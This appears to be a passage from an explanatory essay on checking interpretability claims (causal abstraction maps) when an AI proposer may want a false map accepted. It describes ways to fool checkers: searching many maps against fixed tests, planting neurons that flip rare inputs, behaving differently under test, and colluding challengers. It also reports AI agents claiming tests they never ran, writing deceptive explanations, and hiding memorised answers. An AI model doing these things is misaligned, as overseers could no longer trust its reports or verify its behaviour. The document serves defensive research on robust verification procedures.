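One remedy is to have the second AI write its summary as a smaller high-level model with its own alignment map, which the checker can test directly on the network. Another is to ask the second AI to support its claims with examples. If it claims that the high-level model sometimes predicts a false report, it can supply an input for which this happens, and a program can check that case. A claim that this never happens needs a proof or a complete search, which is easy for a computer with a million combinations but impossible with 2^500.

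Researchers can measure whether people understand a high-level model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a protocol in which people use an explanation to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. In another task, people use the explanation to propose fixes for the network's errors, and researchers count how many work. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor or a lawyer.

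### How well graders judge explanations written by AI

Haklay and colleagues tested how reliable it is to grade interpretability agents by comparing their explanations with published ones, which is the usual method. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of the six circuits and 20 example prompts for each task. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component does, using about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which of the published roles each description matched.

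The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The agent therefore got no credit in the grade for testing its ideas. Some of the matching was also easy. For example, one circuit had only two published roles, so a random choice would be right half the time.

Another problem is that the models may have memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of this. To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share passed 70%, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either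 that Claude had memorized the answers or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

They also tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the network. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. This helps to check which components belong together, but like a swap test, it can't detect a wrong name, because renaming a group doesn't change the score.

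People can grade explanations consistently when they know the right answer. Khan and colleagues had two people rate 68 component descriptions without knowing which language model had written each one. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the AI judges and the people was 0.76. But these raters could compare each description with the component's known role, which someone checking a new submission would not have.

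Reading the final explanation is also a poor way to tell whether an agent tested it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step from their agent, the share of correct task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. Some agents also report tests they never ran. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described agents that claimed to have disabled parts of a network, though nothing in their code did so. Others claimed causal validation but used checks that weren't causal. In one case, the check only looked up whether a component was on the agent's own list.

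Tan's group built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to catch such problems by rerunning the code. Tan said at the time that nobody knew how to evaluate this evaluator. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports a first attempt, in which MechEvalAgent and human experts used the same checklists to assess 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on over 80% of the judgments. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and another 51 that they had missed. When it had no access to the code, or could not run it, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%.

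The experts took 2.2 hours per task on average and still missed many problems, so human review is an imperfect standard too. All three experts co-authored the study, and each piece of research had only one reviewer, so the results don't show how often independent experts would agree.

A checker who reruns the swap tests doesn't have to rely on the proposer's account of them. That account matters more for things that are hard to rerun, such as how the proposer labelled the inputs, which high-level models it tried and dropped, and which inputs it left out. The checker should ask for the code and data behind each of these.

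None of these studies asked people to accept or reject a causal abstraction map. Researchers could adapt the design of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), in which participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a graph, using highlighted regions that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 without. To test maps, researchers could start with networks trained to follow known programs, change some of the rules or names in the correct high-level models, and count how many of the altered maps people accept.

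## When the proposer wants a false map accepted

A proposer that wants a false map accepted can look for errors that the checker's tests miss, whereas an honest proposer's errors have no particular connection to those tests.

Suppose the checker always uses the same 59 swaps and accepts any map that agrees on all of them. A false map with a true IIA of 89% passes with probability 0.89^59, or about 0.1%. This is good protection against an honest proposer who submits one map. But a proposer with a copy of the 59 swaps can try many false maps and submit only one that passes, so the checker sees a single map with a perfect score. If the maps pass independently of one another, 1,000 tries give a 64% chance of finding one that passes, and 5,000 tries give a 99.4% chance. The search takes little compute because each map fails after about nine swaps on average, so 5,000 tries take roughly 45,000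 swaps.

Drawing new swaps after the proposer submits a map solves this problem. The selected map has no advantage on swaps the proposer has never seen, so its chance of passing falls back to 0.1%. Relying on a longer list of fixed swaps would take far more of them. For a rotation of a Llama-3.1-8B layer, with 8 bits for each of the rotation's 8.4 million parameters, the usual correction for choosing among many maps would require about 9.3 billion fixed swaps for a margin of 0.05, compared with 738 new ones.

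A criterion can also reject 99.9% of false maps for a different reason. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 false maps score about 50%, while the remaining one truly scores 100%, perhaps because it uses a dormant pathway or a parasite feature. If the proposer finds and submits that map, it will pass 59 new swaps or any larger number. More swaps don't help because the score is accurate. The map still misdescribes how the network reaches its answers, and the checker needs a different kind of test to detect this.

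The rejection rate for randomly drawn maps is therefore a poor guide to the rejection rate for false maps from an adversarial proposer. A sound criterion must make acceptance unlikely for every false map, including the one a strong search would select.

Two results suggest that AI systems exploit weak tests, though neither concerns causal abstraction maps. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found that language models can write misleading explanations of a network's features that an AI overseer accepts. In June 2026, METR, which measures AI capabilities, found that the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored.

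### Loose criteria and their repairs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats causal abstraction as one of several methods that fit a simpler substitute to a network. Each method specifies which substitutes are allowed, which causal questions they should answer and how error is measured. A proposer who controls any of these choices can make a false map look better than it is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. Several common criteria do not meet this standard.

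#### Tests chosen by the proposer

A proposer who picks the swaps can leave out those that fail, and may also be able to choose a scoring method that gives the map a higher score. Asiaee scored the same MNIST abstraction in several ways and got similar results when each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped. At 50%, the abstraction scored 67% when he counted matching answers and 58% when he compared the output probabilities.

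The checker should choose the inputs, the swaps and the score, and keep the random draw secret until the proposer has submitted the map. This doesn't help if the checker's distribution leaves out the inputs on which the map fails. A proposer who can guess the distribution may fit the map to it.

#### A threshold without a baseline

Requiring an IIA of 95% offers no protection if the empty map also scores 95%. Percentages on other scales can be just as misleading. On the scale that Redwood Research used for causal scrubbing, 0% is the loss from shuffled labels, which is worse than the loss from a sensible guess. The explanation of the parentheses network scored 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Predicting a 26% chance of being balanced for every string gives a loss of only 0.573, but a reader couldn't tell from the percentage that this constant guess does better. The explanation may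 still be useful, because the network is very confident and its mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss.

The checker can report the scores of the empty map, the whole-layer map and whole-state patching next to the submitted map's score. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies how models explain themselves, adds stricter controls. It fits a direction to shuffled labels with the same procedure, tries a random direction matched to the spread of the data, and measures the actual size of the edits. If the direction fitted to shuffled labels works as well as the real one, the fitting procedure probably accounts for the effect. A proposer can still search for a false map that beats every baseline.

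#### An unlimited class of maps

Without a limit on the change of coordinates, a proposer can make almost any high-level model fit. The checker should announce the permitted class before the proposer starts, with linear maps as the default. This restriction rejects some true maps and still admits parasite features. The checker can look for these features by fitting a few absurd high-level models.

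#### A high-level model that is trivially true

Causal scrubbing lets the proposer rewrite a network's computation, even in trivial forms. Redwood Research gives the example of a lookup table. If the network never makes a mistake, its loss is zero on every input, so a function that always returns zero is also a valid form. Neither form explains how the network gets its answers. Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic.

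For a causal abstraction map, the checker can require intermediate variables and limit the length of the rules. For each variable, the checker should also set a minimum share of tests on which a swap must change the prediction. A proposer can meet these requirements with a true but obvious variable, such as the identity of the first object, mapped to a layer that only copies the input, so a person still has to decide whether the model explains anything interesting.

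#### An omitted mechanism

A map may be right about the parts it names but leave out another part that also affects the answer. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* reports results on networks that had a separate route for the pointer digit, a route every candidate model omitted. Testing only where the candidates disagreed usually ended with an invalid certificate, while tests chosen at random, whether or not the candidates disagreed, refuted the candidates in 97% of runs.

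The checker can also overwrite every part that the map treats as irrelevant. The new values should come from other inputs, because setting a part to zero can hide its role. Redwood Research gives the example of a three-module network that normally uses the first two modules but switches to the third when the second is zero. Setting the second module to zero barely affects performance, so it looks irrelevant. Giving it its value from another input makes performance much worse.

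Even then, averages can hide an omission. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs whose algorithms they knew. Some false hypotheses got a perfect score because scrubbing improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others, and the changes cancelled in the average. Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs on each input prevents this, but it won't reveal a mechanism that is inactive on all the tested inputs.

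#### Failures too rare to sample

A proposer who expects 1,000 tests can look for a map that fails once in 10,000 swaps. Such a map passes all the tests about 90% of the time. If someone relies on it for a million predictions a day, about 100 of them will be wrong. Running more tests can catch rarer failures, but the proposer can respond by looking for a map that fails even less often.

To rule out rare failures, the checker needs a certificate or a set of inputs small enough to test completely. Symmetry can also help, though few tasks have a suitable one. The answer to the equality task doesn't change if the 100 objects exchange names, so users can rename them at random before every run. Someone who knows that the network fails on one input then can't cause the failure on purpose, because renaming turns that input into a random one with the same pattern of matches. Renaming doesn't change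 the average failure rate for that pattern.

### When the proposer shaped the network

A proposer who helped train the network can create new failures instead of relying on those that already exist. In the equality task with 100 objects, it could add a few neurons that reverse the answer on just one of the 10^8 inputs. A swap of the first equality exposes the change only if that input is the base, so 738 random swaps have about a one in 135,000 chance of detecting it.

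A proposer who controls the network weakens sampled tests more than any other check. A sample estimates how often a map fails, and the proposer can make failures as rare as it likes while choosing exactly which inputs fail. A complete test or a valid proof gives the same guarantee whoever trained the network. The proposer can make the network hard to prove anything about, but the checker can refuse to accept a map without a proof. The checker will then reject some true maps for lack of a proof, which is usually a smaller loss than accepting a planted false one.

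The proposer could also train the network to pass swap tests. An existing technique, strict interchange intervention training, adjusts a network so that swaps inside it have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in a known program, and penalises contributions from other components. It produced the small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test their agents. The technique has a legitimate purpose, but a proposer could in principle use it to make a misleading map work on ordinary inputs while another mechanism takes over on unusual ones.

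Similar manipulation has worked on other explanation methods. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which researchers designed networks to produce misleading explanations. The methods in those studies mostly explain a decision by highlighting parts of the input, so the studies don't show how easily someone could fool a swap test.

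The proposer may be the network under study. Such a network may be no better than another AI at explaining its own weights. But if it can recognise a test, it may behave differently during testing than in ordinary use, and a map can then pass every test without describing the network's ordinary behaviour. The checker can make this harder by mixing test inputs with real ones and by fixing the weights before testing starts. Having another system propose the map also helps, provided the network under study had no part in training that system.

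### Paying a second AI to find counterexamples

The checker could reward a second AI, the challenger, for every counterexample it finds. Confirming a counterexample takes a single swap, so the checker doesn't need to trust the challenger or understand how it searched. One counterexample refutes the proposer's claim only if the claim is exact, at least within a stated set of inputs.

A challenger's failure to find a counterexample is much harder to interpret. Suppose half of all submitted maps are false. If the challenger finds a counterexample to 90% of false maps, a map that survives has about a 9% chance of being false. If the challenger catches only 20%, the chance is 44%. The checker can estimate the challenger's success rate by adding maps with known errors to the submissions. But an adversarial proposer will choose errors that are harder to find, so the estimate will probably be too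 high.

The challenger may also collude with the proposer. Rewarding it for counterexamples discourages this only if it prefers the reward to having the map accepted. Using several challengers that come from different developers and cannot communicate with the proposer reduces the risk. Challengers that are copies of the proposer may overlook the same errors even if they aren't trying to collude.

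Wäldchen and colleagues analyse a similar problem in image classification. A classifier receives only a small piece of each image. A helper chooses pieces that lead it to the correct class, and an opponent chooses pieces that might mislead it. The classifier isn't told which of them chose a piece, and it may answer "don't know".

Without the opponent, the helper and the classifier can agree on a code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. If the helper always shows sea for a boat and sky for an island, the classifier is right every time, although neither piece distinguishes boats from islands. An opponent can defeat this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. The classifier then has to answer "don't know" when it sees sea or sky, and the helper has to choose pieces that distinguish the classes.

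The guarantee Wäldchen and colleagues prove depends on how strong the opponent is relative to the helper. Even a perfect opponent may not be enough if the data is unbalanced. In one of their examples, the first class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of a single fruit and one of six fish. Each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so the classifier can't infer the class from seeing one. Yet if the helper shows fish for the first class and fruit for the second, the classifier is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and the opponent can exploit only the other two. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) warns that such imbalances let a helper score well with uninformative features.

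These results concern which parts of an image carry information about its class, not how a network computes its answer. They still suggest that a challenger should be at least as capable as the proposer, and that a problem may exist even if the challenger doesn't find one.

A challenger also can't find a counterexample if the map predicts every swap correctly but misdescribes the network. The checker should therefore also reward the challenger for rival high-level models that pass the same tests, and for evidence that the map omits a mechanism. For example, the challenger could look for the replacement that changes the output most among those the map treats as harmless.

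### An acceptance procedure

The checker can combine these repairs in a fixed order, with the cheapest steps first.

1. Have the proposer freeze the high-level model, the alignment map and the exact claim. The claim must name the network's weights, the permitted inputs and the class of maps.
2. Read the high-level model. Reject it if it has no useful intermediate variables, is too long, or contains a rule that a program can't run.
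3. Calculate the scores of the empty and whole-layer maps, and set the acceptance criterion for each variable and each kind of pair.
4. Draw new swaps in secret and run them.
5. Overwrite the parts that the map treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs, and compare the outputs one input at a time.
6. Compare the map's effects with whole-state patching, and fit shuffled labels and rival high-level models.
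7. Offer the map to challengers whose success rate on known errors is high.
8. Require a certificate or a complete test if the claim is exact or the proposer influenced the network. Otherwise, accept only a statistical claim and state which failure rates the tests rule out.

For example, suppose the handcrafted equality network, with 100 evenly spaced objects and ε = 0.02, has four spare neurons added to its first hidden layer, with no connections to later layers. A true map assigns each equality to the neurons that hold the distance between the two objects it compares. A false map assigns the first equality correctly but the second to the spare neurons. The proposer supports the false map with 738 swaps of the first equality, all successful.

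The checker ignores those results and tests both equalities on all four kinds of pair. If it runs 99 swaps for each equality on each kind and all 792 succeed, the IIA is at least 95% for every kind, with 95% confidence overall.

| Check | True map | False map |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the high-level model | Passes | Passes |
| 396 swaps of the first equality | All succeed | All succeed |
| 396 swaps of the second equality | All succeed | All 198 fail where base and source differ on the second equality |
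| Overwriting the rest of the hidden layer | The output never changes | The output reverses when the second equality changes |
| Proof covering every swap | The three-case proof is valid | No valid proof exists |
| Decision | Accept the exact claim | Reject |

The checker could reject the false map after its first failed swap. The true map also has to pass steps 6 and 7, but the proof is what justifies accepting the exact claim for all 10^16 pairs.

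Suppose the proposer built the network and added neurons that reverse the answer on one input. It submits the map from the true column and leaves out the added neurons. This map will almost certainly pass steps 1 to 6, because the added neurons are inactive on nearly every input, including those that supply the replacement values. A challenger reading the weights would probably notice the extra connections in a network this small, but might miss them in a large one. Step 8 catches the problem, because the network's score no longer follows the formula in the proof. The checker should reject the exact claim but could still accept the true claim that the IIA is at least 95%.

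### Testing the procedure on known networks

To measure how often a procedure accepts false maps, researchers must know which maps are false. The 84 networks in the benchmark by Khan and colleagues would be a good place to start, because researchers can write down the correct map for each from its known program.

A trial could use three kinds of submission for each network: the correct map, a map with a random error, and a false map from an AI that earns a reward only if the checker accepts it. The checker wouldn't know which was which. The difference between the acceptance rates for the random errors and the AI's false maps would show how much protection the procedure loses against an adversary. Researchers could let the AI try 10, 1,000 or 100,000 maps before submitting one, to see how quickly false acceptances increase with the number of tries. In another version, the AI could also help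 train the network.

More than one high-level model can correctly describe the same network, so the researchers would need a fair way to decide whether an unexpected map is false. For small networks, they could run every swap, then check the proposed variables against the known program. They should also count how many true maps the procedure rejects, because a procedure that rejected every map would catch all the false ones.

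Eighty-four networks are enough for a first trial, but not for a strong guarantee. If the checker accepted none of 84 independently selected false maps, the researchers could rule out a false acceptance rate above about 3.5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 maps with no false acceptances. These bounds would apply only to proposers about as capable as the one in the trial.

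The programs should be new so that neither side can rely on memory. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, Claude had memorised the name-completion circuit and recognised it, but didn't mention this during its analysis. Khan and colleagues left two versions of that task out of their benchmark for this reason.

Parts of such a trial already exist. Scheurer and colleagues made correct hypotheses progressively worse and tested whether causal scrubbing detected the errors, but no adversary chose those errors. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* includes six digit-reading networks with a known, planted mixture of shape and colour. For these networks, 98% of the certificates were correct, but no proposer was trying to mislead the checker. Khan and colleagues used AI agents as proposers, but didn't reward them for false explanations. No published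 trial appears to have tested a procedure for accepting causal abstraction maps against a proposer rewarded for getting false maps accepted.
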